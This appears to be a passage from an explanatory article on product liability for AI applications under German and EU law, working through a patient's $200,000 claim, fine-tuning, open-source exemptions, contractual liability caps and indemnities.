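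If the application had launched in 2025, the old law would normally apply, though an update that substantially modified the product could bring it under the new one. It is unclear whether replacing the core model would count as such a modification. According to Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*, the German company might count as the manufacturer of a modified model under the German reform if it had fine-tuned the model on its own data. If the company had instead downloaded a free open-source model that its developer supplied outside any commercial activity, the patient could claim from the company but not from the developer. Courts will have to decide whether an open-weight model from a large AI company counts as open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

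Suppose the patient sues only the German company and wins the full $200,000. The company then tries to recover the money from the provider, but their contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees. If the application sends a million short requests a month to a cheap model such as GPT-6 Luna, at about $450 a month, the cap is $5,400. With the more expensive GPT-6 Astra, it would be $432,000, enough to cover the whole claim. If the German courts enforce the cap, a company using Luna must pay at least $194,600 itself. The patient could avoid the cap by suing the provider directly, since she never agreed to it. But if the contract also contains an indemnity in the provider's favour, the provider may pay her and then recover the money from the German company.
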